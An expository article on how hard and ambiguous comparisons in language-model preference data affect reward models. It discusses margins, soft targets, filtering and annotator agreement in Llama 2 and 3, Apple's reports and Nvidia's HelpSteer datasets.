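# Difficulty and ambiguity of comparisons in language-model preference data

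## Preference pairs, reward models and what makes a comparison hard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Developers turned to it because many qualities they want in an answer, such as tact or good sense about what to refuse, are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early source of the idea, a person compared short stretches of a program's behaviour, and the program learned from those comparisons instead of from a reward supplied by its environment. For language models, people compare text in preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two responses. A person called an annotator judges which response is better. The better response is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

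Many pairs are easy to judge. Others are hard because the responses are nearly tied, one contains a mistake that few people would notice, or people have good reasons to disagree about which is better. The usual training method gives every pair the same kind of label, but some researchers try to measure how hard each pair is and use that measurement in training.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

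For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowd workers hold open-ended conversations with a language model and pick the more helpful and honest of two possible responses at each turn. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI instead had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36.

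Both responses in a preference pair may be wrong, and the "chosen" one merely less so, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Language models, rather than human annotators, now supply many of the labels, although Lambert says leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The developer then trains a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a copy of a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the reward. What matters is the reward difference Δ, the score of one response minus the score of the other; adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links Δ to human choices. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B is

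σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function. Put the other way round, Δ is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks A. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. With Δ now standing for the chosen score minus the rejected score, that amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(Δ).

The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − 1, which is always negative, so every pair pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. The size of the push equals the probability the reward model assigns to an annotator preferring the rejected response. At Δ = 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the chosen response, so the push has size 0.27. By Δ = 3, it has fallen to about 0.05.

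| Δ | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 |

In the last stage the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches a similar goal by training the language model on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model.)

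This last stage depends on the size of the reward difference as well as its sign. The language model that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies its original odds of writing A rather than B by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is A's reward minus B's and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a difference of 3 multiplies them by about 400. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but the effect is in the same direction. If the reward model assigns very different rewards to two responses that people found almost equally good, the language model learns to strongly favor one of them.

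### What a single label leaves out

Ten annotators might all prefer response A in one pair but split six to four in favor of A in another. A developer who collects one judgment per pair from these annotators will always record "A chosen" for the first pair, and will record it for the second about 60% of the time. When both pairs are labeled "A chosen", their records have the same form, and the loss has the same slope for both at any given reward difference Δ. The other 40% of the time, the second pair gets the opposite label, with no reduction in weight to reflect the disagreement.

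Developers often know more about a comparison than which response won, but they discard the extra information. Anthropic's interface let workers say how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest stated preference and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight". Lambert describes keeping only the winner and loser as still the most common practice, although some teams have used preference strength in training, as a margin inside the loss or as a soft target between 0 and 1.

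Some information survives because a reward model learns from many pairs at once. Suppose that annotators prefer A in a share p of pairs that look alike to the model. The average slope of the loss over those pairs is then σ(Δ) − p, which reaches zero when the predicted preference equals p. If 73% of annotators prefer A, the scores settle about 1 apart. Bai and colleagues found something close to this in practice. When they trained a reward model only on helpfulness data, the share of test pairs it ranked correctly followed σ(Δ) closely, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. But this works only when the data contains similar pairs. If a pair has one label and nothing similar in the data, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows and never reaches a minimum, however close the responses were.

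### Four reasons a pair can be hard

Some comparisons are hard because the two responses are equally good. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair from Anthropic's data in which a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The correct reward difference is near zero, and an annotator forced to pick one chooses more or less at random.

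Other pairs contain a real difference that is hard to see. For example, one response may contain a correct program and the other a program with a single logical error. Bai and colleagues describe a pair about the US presidential election in which the better response admits not knowing the answer and the worse one is fluent, detailed and subtly wrong. Their reward models strongly favoured the worse one. Annotators can miss such errors too. Anthropic did not expect its crowd workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with broken links. For pairs like these, the correct reward difference is large even if annotators' votes are split.

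Such pairs are also harder to learn from, for a reason separate from their labels. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that the update to the reward model is the slope σ(Δ) − 1 multiplied by a second factor, which depends on how differently the model represents the two responses internally. When the responses are nearly identical on the surface, that factor is small, so the pair produces a weak update even if the model ranks it the wrong way round. They propose dividing each pair's loss by the distance between the two representations, and report gains of over 5% on a test category made up largely of correct and flawed solutions. A drawback of any such scheme seems to be that two equally good responses can also look alike, and rescaling would then amplify the effect of an arbitrary label. Xie and colleagues argue that in well-curated data a small distance often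 marks a meaningful difference, so the benefit probably depends on the curation.

Some labels are simply annotator errors. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one," while the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice. The comparison is easy, but the annotator misread it, clicked the wrong button or was not paying attention. The remedy is to correct the label or drop it.

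Finally, people can differ legitimately, in taste or in how they read the prompt. Lambert gives the example of a brisk and a warm reply to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. Different users would want different replies. Ouyang and colleagues note that their annotators had not written the prompts, so they could interpret a request differently from what the user intended. Datasets that keep several judgments per pair, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2, let researchers look for these causes in real disagreements.

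When two responses are equally good, or differ in a way that is hard to see, more evidence can uncover a fact about the pair, which is not true of differences of taste. More votes on a true tie will settle near 50%, which is the right answer. For a hidden difference, a developer can run the code, check the citation or ask an expert, and then train on the corrected label at full weight. Extra votes also help, provided that each annotator is right more often than not. If annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. If most of them are misled by the same dead link, extra votes reinforce the mistake.

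When annotators differ in taste, collecting more votes gives a better estimate of the share of the annotator pool that holds each view. An even split then gives Δ = 0, the same value as a true tie. In a true tie like the running question, either response would satisfy almost everyone, but when half of users want a reply and half dislike it, either choice will disappoint many people. A majority label would be even worse than Δ = 0, because it records the losing side's view as an error.

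Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, bases this distinction on the role annotators play. If they stand in for the developer, applying its standards to cases it has no time to judge, disagreement is noise and a single label is usually appropriate. If they provide evidence about an objective fact, a majority label is defensible by the voting arithmetic above. If they provide evidence about what a community thinks, the spread of opinion is what is being measured, and the share of votes is the better target. Annotators may also have some authority to decide, as representatives of the public, and how to combine their votes is then a question of fairness rather than statistics. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to its role. That seems right for preference pairs, where one comparison often mixes a factual error with a matter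 of tone.

### How often annotators agree

Early published figures showed how common hard pairs are. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, on roughly 320 test pairs that they suspected were an unrepresentative sample. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group 77.3% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of the annotators whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, about the rate at which those annotators agreed with one another. Later figures are not obviously higher. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following with four annotators per pair, reports average agreement of 67.0% between each annotator and the others, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types.

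An agreement rate does not show why annotators disagree. Agreement would be 73% if every pair had a right answer and each annotator independently found it 84% of the time, but also if annotators were unanimous on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the other 54%. A developer should look for better annotators in the first case and use softer labels in the second.

Raw agreement also flatters annotators, because two people choosing at random between two responses agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

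κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both responses win equally often, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, and 63% to only 0.26.

When annotators also rate how strong their preference is, plain kappa is a poor fit because it treats "slightly better" against "much better" as a complete disagreement. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the total observed penalty to the total penalty expected by chance. On a five-point scale running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", the penalty is 1 for neighbouring ratings and 16 for opposite ends. If the scale has no tie, "A slightly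 better" and "B slightly better" are neighbours, so disagreeing about the winner can carry the same penalty as disagreeing only about whether A is slightly or much better.

### RewardBench and its successor

Disagreement also makes reward models harder to test. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that accuracy on older test sets, which were taken from human preference data, is limited to between 60 and 70% because annotators disagree. Their public test instead uses pairs in which one response is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. It covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model ranks the better response first, so guessing gives 50%.

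*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original *RewardBench*, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided contested preferences. Both tests therefore mainly measure whether a reward model can find real differences that are hard to see, and a method that helps it handle divided opinion could leave the score unchanged or even lower it.

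The newer test covers responses of equal quality in a small set of 102 prompts called Ties. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score all seven close together and above every wrong answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) still evaluates on the test. But *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) both leave out the Ties prompts because their procedure picks one winner from four responses, so their scores don't measure how a judge treats equally good responses.

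## Llama 2 and Llama 3: stated preference strength as a margin

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download, with a detailed account of the preference data behind its chat version. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe how annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses, picked the better one and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Annotators could not declare a tie, so ties went into the bottom level along with pairs they felt unable to judge. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained two reward models on them, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

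The plain loss −log σ(Δ) takes no account of these ratings. To make use of them, Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin m from the reward difference:

−log σ(Δ − m).

The margin depends on the rating, and they tried two schedules.

| Rating | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 |

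The slope of the loss is now σ(Δ − m) − 1. With a margin of 3, a pair whose scores are already 3 apart has a slope of magnitude 0.50, the same as a pair with equal scores and no margin. Without the margin, the magnitude would be 0.05. Strongly preferred pairs therefore keep contributing to the updates at score gaps where their effect would otherwise be small.

The loss keeps falling as Δ grows past the margin, so a margin of 3 doesn't make 3 the ideal difference. *GaugeVLM* (2026), a paper on spatial training for models that handle images and text, makes this point about the equivalent loss in DPO. It also contains what may be the best argument for using margins. Suppose that every pair has one undisputed label, and that the reward model can produce only a limited total Δ across all pairs. The plain loss is then lowest when Δ is the same for every pair, because that loss doesn't depend on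 preference strength. With margins, the loss is lowest when Δ − m is the same for every pair, so Δ is 3 larger for a pair with a margin of 3 than for a pair with no margin.

### Accuracy at each level of strength

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as test data. Accuracy on these depended heavily on how strongly the annotator had preferred the chosen response.

| Reward model | Test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
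|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

On pairs with the weakest stated preference, both models did little better than chance. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to annotators' subjectivity and to fine differences between similar responses. They add that annotators also agree with each other less often on these pairs.

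An accuracy as low as 54.7% could be close to the best any model can do when annotators are this divided. If only 55% of annotators would prefer the more popular response, no model that sees only the text can match their labels more than 55% of the time. A developer needs several judgments per pair to find out how much of the error comes from the model rather than from disagreement among annotators.

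*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small measurement of this limit. Participants chose between two answers from an assistant and judged some of the pairs again in a later session. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) they had first rated "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had rated "slightly better". Knowing a person's first choice on a weak pair would therefore have predicted the later choice only 59% of the time. The samples are small, and the scale included "about the same", so some participants may have changed to a tie rather than to the other response. The researchers still thought the weak preferences too inconsistent to test models on, and used only the "much better" pairs.

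Noisy labels probably don't explain all of the Meta reward models' errors. Average accuracy was still rising with more data and larger models when Touvron and colleagues stopped, so the models had not reached the limit set by the labels. GPT-4, which had no training on Meta's labels or guidelines, agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs, compared with 63.2% for Meta's helpfulness model.

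Strongly preferred pairs make it much easier to distinguish a good reward model from a bad one. On helpfulness pairs rated "significantly better", Meta's helpfulness model ranked 80.7% correctly and its safety model 64.6%. Because the two are the same kind of model, the safety model's lower score is a real weakness. At the bottom preference level, they were only 2.5 points apart. Clear criteria also make pairs easier. The safety model ranked 94.3% of pairs correctly when one response was safe and the other unsafe, against 56.9% when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe.

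Touvron and colleagues argue that the reward model's accuracy on the more distinct pairs matters most for the final chat model. This seems plausible, because a user loses little when the reward model misranks two nearly equal responses, but they don't test the claim.

### Small gains and more extreme scores

Meta tested whether the margin helped by training the helpfulness model with each schedule and with no margin, then comparing accuracy on the helpfulness test set.

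| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The small margin raised average accuracy by 0.5 points and the large one by 0.4. The gains were largest on the clearest pairs, at 1.3 points with the small margin and 1.6 with the large one. On near-ties, accuracy with the large margin was 0.2 points lower than with no margin and 0.7 points lower than with the small one, possibly because near-ties have a margin of zero in both schedules, so their share of the total gradient shrinks as the other margins grow. At Δ = 1, the loss gradient with respect to Δ has a magnitude of 0.27 for a near-tie under either schedule. For a "significantly better" pair,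 it is 0.50 under the small schedule and 0.88 under the large one.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 1,000 comparisons held out from each of 14 batches, the helpfulness test set had at most 14,000 pairs. If two reward models ranked one pair in ten differently, the standard error of the gap in accuracy between them would be about 0.3 points, before counting any variation between training runs. Both average gains would then be within two standard errors of zero. The figures for single levels come from fewer pairs and are less certain, so the 0.2-point loss on near-ties is weak evidence of harm. The steady improvement on clear pairs as the margin grows suggests a real but modest effect there.

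The margin changed the scores themselves more visibly. Touvron and colleagues plotted the rewards each model gave the test responses and found that the margin had split the distribution into two peaks, one at high scores and one at low scores. The larger margin split it more sharply. This is roughly what one would expect from a loss that keeps pushing the scores of clear winners and losers apart.

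The split worried Touvron and colleagues because they used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, in the last rounds of training. PPO makes a response more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the expected reward. When rewards form two humps, moving a response from the low group to the high one raises its reward much more than improving it within its group. Developers can rescale rewards to a standard spread before running PPO, but this leaves the humps in place. Touvron and colleagues recommended more work on reward calibration and did not say that the split had damaged Llama 2.

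### What a margin does to calibration

A reward model is calibrated if σ(Δ) equals the share of annotators who prefer A. The plain loss produces a calibrated model when the data contains many similar pairs, but adding a margin disrupts the calibration.

Take a group of pairs that look alike to the reward model, where a share p of annotators prefer A. Suppose for now that everyone gives the same strength rating, so that the margin is m whichever response they choose. An annotator who picks A contributes a loss of −log σ(Δ − m). One who picks B contributes −log σ(−Δ − m), because the chosen score minus the rejected score is then −Δ. The average loss is

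L(Δ) = −p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m).

Its slope is (1 − p) σ(Δ + m) − p σ(m − Δ), which equals zero when

p / (1 − p) = (1 + e^(Δ − m)) / (1 + e^(−Δ − m)).

With m = 0 the right-hand side simplifies to e^Δ, so if 90% of annotators prefer A, the plain loss is minimized at Δ = log 9, or about 2.2. With a margin of 1, the loss is minimized at a Δ of about 3.1, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 96%. The table gives the minimizing Δ for other cases, with the predicted preference in brackets.

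| Annotators who prefer A | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 60% | 0.41 (60%) | 0.73 (68%) | 2.32 (91%) |
| 75% | 1.10 (75%) | 1.78 (86%) | 3.70 (98%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99%) |

An even split stays at zero, but the margin exaggerates every majority. With a margin of 3, a 60% majority produces a slightly larger reward difference than a 90% majority does under the plain loss. The exaggeration carries over to the language model. At a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the ideal language model multiplies its original odds of writing A by 81 when Δ is 2.2, and by about 490 when Δ is 3.1. (Weighting the loss by strength, as Nvidia later did, avoids this particular distortion, because multiplying both sides' losses by the same number leaves the resting point unchanged.)

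Annotators on opposite sides of a vote often differ in how strongly they hold their preference. Suppose half rate A "significantly better", with a margin of 3, while the other half lean towards B but are unsure, with a margin of 0. The loss is then lowest when A scores 1.5 higher than B. For any even split, this difference is half the difference between the two margins. The plain loss would give both responses the same score. Some developers may prefer the result with margins, since the people who prefer A care more. But the reward difference then mixes how many people prefer A with how much they prefer it, and σ(Δ) no longer predicts how a vote would go.

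Even with a margin, training keeps widening the score gap between the two responses in a pair that is unlike any other in the data, so their final scores still depend on when training stops. Meta trained its reward models for a single pass over the data because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments.

Touvron and colleagues described their reward models as well calibrated, but in a looser sense. They had three annotators rate the quality of each response on its own, using a seven-point scale, and compared those ratings with the average reward. This check requires only that better responses score higher on average, so a reward model can do well on it even if σ(Δ) overstates every majority.

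### More near-ties, and no margin in Llama 3

Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs in the bottom level grew sharply and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improvements in the models, which meant that annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers. Two other changes may also have contributed: Meta had asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones, and it kept adding new annotators. The later ratings also dominate the full dataset, since the last batch held about 249,000 comparisons and the first held 5,600.

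A shift like this lowers average accuracy even if the reward model is as good as before. Suppose the helpfulness model keeps its accuracy at each level. It would average 70.2% on a test set with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of pairs at the four levels, from strongest to weakest, and 61.7% with those shares reversed. Developers who compare average accuracy across successive batches therefore need to check the mix of ratings first.

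In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta kept the four-level rating and renamed the bottom level "marginally better", but removed the margin from the loss. The only reason given is "diminishing improvements after data scaling". That fits the earlier ablation, where the margin added at most half a point. More data may also partly replace the margin, because a larger dataset contains more similar pairs, from which the reward model can learn how consistently annotators favor one kind of response.

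Meta still used the ratings, but as a filter. It trained both the reward model and the language model (through DPO) only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better", a stricter version of Anthropic's 2022 filter. After this filtering, a margin could only have separated the top two levels from each other, with values of 3 and 2 under the large schedule and 1 and 2/3 under the small one. Meta published no experiment that tests removing the margin and adding the filter separately, so it is unclear whether the filter replaced the margin's benefit or whether that benefit had already disappeared.

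The two levels that Meta discarded presumably contain many of the pairs on which similar comparisons go both ways. Those pairs pull Δ back towards zero, so a reward model trained only on clear wins gets less training in giving equally good responses equal scores.

That drawback, like the miscalibration from a margin, probably mattered less for Llama 3 than it would have for Llama 2. Meta mostly used the new reward model for rejection sampling, which means generating several responses to a prompt (typically 10 to 30) and training on the one with the highest reward. This choice depends only on the order of the scores. Meta then ran DPO directly on the human comparisons, having found that it needed less computing power than PPO for large models and performed better. Stretched or two-humped rewards would have done little harm in this procedure, so calibration is unlikely to be the main reason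 Meta gave up the margin.

Llama 3 also added a step in which annotators could improve the response they had chosen, either by editing it directly or by prompting the model with feedback. For some prompts this gave Meta three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Editing can produce a pair with a fairly reliable winner even when both original responses are good. However, the ranking does not show how large the improvement was, and a light edit could easily produce another near-tie.

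### Strength ratings in later reports

Developers still collect strength ratings but have not settled on how to use them. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert finds no single best practice among the many modified losses for reward models. His example of a margin, unlike Meta's, is the difference between separate quality scores for the two responses, so a response rated 5 paired with one rated 2 gives a margin of 3.

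Apple collected ratings on the same four levels as Llama 2 but used them differently. Its 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes a loss with soft targets, in which a stronger rating sets a higher target for the predicted preference σ(Δ). Apple found that this worked better than Llama 2's margin. One clear advantage of soft targets is that the loss on even an isolated pair is lowest at a finite Δ. If the target for "slightly better" is 0.6, the loss is lowest at Δ ≈ 0.4 and rises if the scores move further apart. With a margin, further separation always lowers the loss on that pair. But the developer has to choose a number for "slightly better", and one person's mild preference is not equivalent to 60% of people preferring that response.

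A year later, in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple reported that human graders disagreed about which response was better in about 20–30% of a random sample of its preference data, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. They tended to disagree on the same prompts where they had trouble judging how helpful each response was. Apple used this pattern to choose prompts for reinforcement learning. It trained a separate reward model to predict whether a prompt's preference labels would be consistent with its helpfulness ratings, then selected the prompts that scored highest among those with similar meanings. Compared with Apple's previous set of text prompts, the new set raised results by 4% on Arena Hard, a public test of chat models, and overall satisfaction among human raters by 1.3–2.0%. The two sets may have differed in other ways, so consistency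 might not account for the whole gain.

ByteDance used a five-level scale to compare responses for the reward model behind its image-and-text system, according to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). To save time, it showed annotators a ranking from its latest reward model as a starting point. An annotator with no strong view can accept that ranking, which would make hard pairs look more settled than they are.

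## Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets: from attribute ratings to weighted preferences

Meta described Llama 2's preference data in detail but did not release it, so outside researchers could not repeat its margin experiment. Nvidia has released much of the data behind its own reward models in a series of datasets called HelpSteer, under a license that allows commercial use. Zhilin Wang is the first author of every paper in the series. The early datasets contain ratings of single responses, and the later ones contain comparisons with a stated preference strength. Nvidia collected both for one set of about 10,000 prompts, which let it test how much a comparison adds to a pair of ratings and whether a margin is the best way to use preference strength.

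| Dataset | Released | Size | Annotators per item | What annotators provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | November 2023 | 37,120 responses | 1 | Ratings on five attributes |
| HelpSteer2 | June 2024 | 21,362 responses (10,681 prompts) | 3–5 | Ratings on five attributes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | 7,118 pairs after filtering | 3–5 | Preference, strength and a written reason |
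| HelpSteer3, feedback | March 2025 | 81,642 responses | 3–5 | Written feedback |
| HelpSteer3, preferences | March 2025 | 40,476 pairs | 3–5 | Preference, strength and a written reason |

### Rating one response at a time

For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 US annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall judgment. Correctness means the response includes all the relevant facts and no errors, and coherence means it is consistent and clear. Complexity is the amount of expertise needed to write the response, and verbosity is the amount of detail in it. These last four attributes together explain 73% of the variance in helpfulness.

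Nvidia collected ratings mainly because a comparison doesn't show why a response won. If longer responses usually win, a reward model can learn to reward length itself. A separate verbosity rating helps the model distinguish length from quality. Ratings also take less work when a prompt has many responses, because the number of ratings grows linearly with the number of responses, while the number of possible comparisons grows quadratically.

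The first dataset was noisy, with only one annotator per response. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on it, and 88.8% after training on its successor. For the successor, described in *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took most prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and generated two responses to each. At least three annotators rated each response, and if their helpfulness ratings were more than 2 points apart, two more annotators rated it. Each annotator rated both responses to a prompt in sequence, which let them compare the two informally and give a much better response a much higher score.

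Annotators' agreement on helpfulness started at a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after Nvidia clarified its guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and kept only the three most similar ratings of each response. Nvidia then dropped the prompts whose remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total, which raised kappa to 0.791. In all, Nvidia and its vendor, Scale AI, threw out about half of the annotations.

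The final kappa for coherence was only 0.428, but this may understate how well annotators agreed. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, and when nearly every response gets a high rating, annotators would often agree by chance, so small disagreements reduce kappa a lot.

Nvidia trained its reward models to predict the ratings directly using regression, which minimizes the squared difference between predicted and actual scores. A regression score can be interpreted on its own (4 is "perfectly helpful"), while a Bradley–Terry score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

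### Turning ratings into pairs

A developer can turn ratings into preference pairs by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's. If response A scores 4 and response B scores 2, A becomes the chosen response, with a preference strength of 2. If both score 3, neither wins, and the developer has to drop the pair or treat it as a tie.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, measured what this conversion loses. HelpSteer2's annotators had rated both responses and then said which one they preferred, but Nvidia had held back the preferences until it had the resources to run experiments on them. The two kinds of label mostly match, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference and difference in helpfulness. Of the strong preferences, 93.4% go with a helpfulness difference of 3 or 4. One would expect a high correlation, since the same people gave both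 judgments in one sitting.

Helpfulness scores lose preference information mainly when both responses in a pair get the same score. In 45.5% of these pairs, annotators still consistently preferred one response. A five-level scale is too coarse to record that one "mostly helpful" response is a bit better than another.

I would expect some of that consistency to be arbitrary, however.

 

"Consistent" here means that the combined preference did not round to zero. If three annotators each pick at random between "Response 1 is slightly better" and "Response 2 is slightly better", all three will pick the same response a quarter of the time. Nvidia also told annotators to prefer the shorter response when two were otherwise tied. Annotators who followed that rule would often pick the same response in a true tie, for a reason that has little to do with quality.

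The subtraction also creates preferences that annotators did not have. In 7.4% of samples, the helpfulness scores differed by at least one point but the combined preference was zero.

Nvidia started with a reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and tested two ways of training it further. Training on pairs converted from the ratings brought the score to 92.9, and training on direct comparisons brought it to 93.7. The converted pairs were unlikely to help, since the model had already learned from the ratings behind them.

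The test with DPO is more informative because the language model had not seen the ratings. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 model as judge and corrects for response length, the language model scored 40.4 after training on direct comparisons and 32.6 after training on converted pairs. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The starting model scored 38.1, so training on converted pairs made it worse. On Arena Hard, both kinds of training lowered the score, from 55.7 to 52.8 with direct comparisons and to 47.7 with converted pairs.

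### From several opinions to one label

Annotators compared the two responses on a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero. A negative score means Response 1 is better and a positive score means Response 2 is better. A magnitude of 1 means "slightly better", 2 "better" and 3 "much better". Nvidia left out a tie option so that annotators would look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid, and Nvidia excluded those annotations.

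It then reduced the annotations for each pair to a single label:

1. Find the three annotations that are most similar.
2. Discard the pair if those three span more than 2 points. This removed 10% of pairs.
3. Take the mean of the three and round it to the nearest whole number.
4. Discard the pair if the result is 0. This removed 22% of the pairs that were left.

Wang and colleagues give the example [−3, −1, 2, 3], in which two annotators prefer each response. The three most similar annotations, [−1, 2, 3], span 4 points, so the pair is excluded. Without the second step, their mean of 1.33 would have been rounded to 1, and the pair would have entered the training data as a slight preference for Response 2.

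Together, these steps keep a pair with three or more annotations exactly when its three most similar annotations all favor the same response. Three such annotations never span more than 2 points, and their mean never rounds to 0. Three annotations that favor different responses span at least 2 points, because the scale has no zero. They pass the second step only if each is −1 or 1, and the pair is then removed because their mean is 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0.

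The 10% of pairs with a wide spread are therefore all diverging preferences, the kind of disagreement that other researchers later studied in the unfiltered annotations. In the 22%, two annotators slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. Of the 9,125 pairs that passed the second step, 7,118 remained at the end, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

Some pairs that divide annotators still remain in the dataset. Suppose five annotators give [−3, −3, 1, 2, 2]. The three most similar annotations are [1, 2, 2], with a mean of 1.67, so the label is "Response 2 is better". The label would be the same if all five annotators had chosen 2, so it doesn't show that two of them found Response 1 much better.

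Extra annotators can also make a true tie look like a consistent preference. If annotators choose at random between −1 and 1, a pair with three annotators is kept 25% of the time and a pair with four is kept 62.5% of the time. A pair with five is always kept, because at least three annotators must agree. More votes normally give a better estimate of how divided people are, but selecting the three most similar votes discards that information.

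### Why agreement rises when disagreement is deleted

The kappa of the raw preferences was 0.489. Selecting the three most similar annotations and removing pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable data.

Filtering of this kind would raise kappa even if the annotations were worthless. If three annotators chose at random between −1 and 1 without reading the responses, any two of them would agree half the time, and kappa would be 0. Nvidia's rules would keep only the quarter of response pairs on which all three happened to agree. Kappa on those pairs would be 1, although the labels would contain no more information than before.

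This happens because kappa compares the observed penalty for disagreement with the penalty expected by chance. Nvidia's rules delete the annotations and pairs with the largest observed penalties, but the expected penalty depends on the overall mix of ratings, which changes much less. Removing the zeros may even increase the expected penalty, because those pairs contain only votes from the middle of the scale.

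The raw figure of 0.489 is the better guide to how far annotators agreed about these responses. The filtering ensures that the three retained annotators agree on the winner, so they can differ only on how strongly they prefer it. The filtered figure of 0.878 is therefore not comparable with agreement in datasets that weren't filtered this way.

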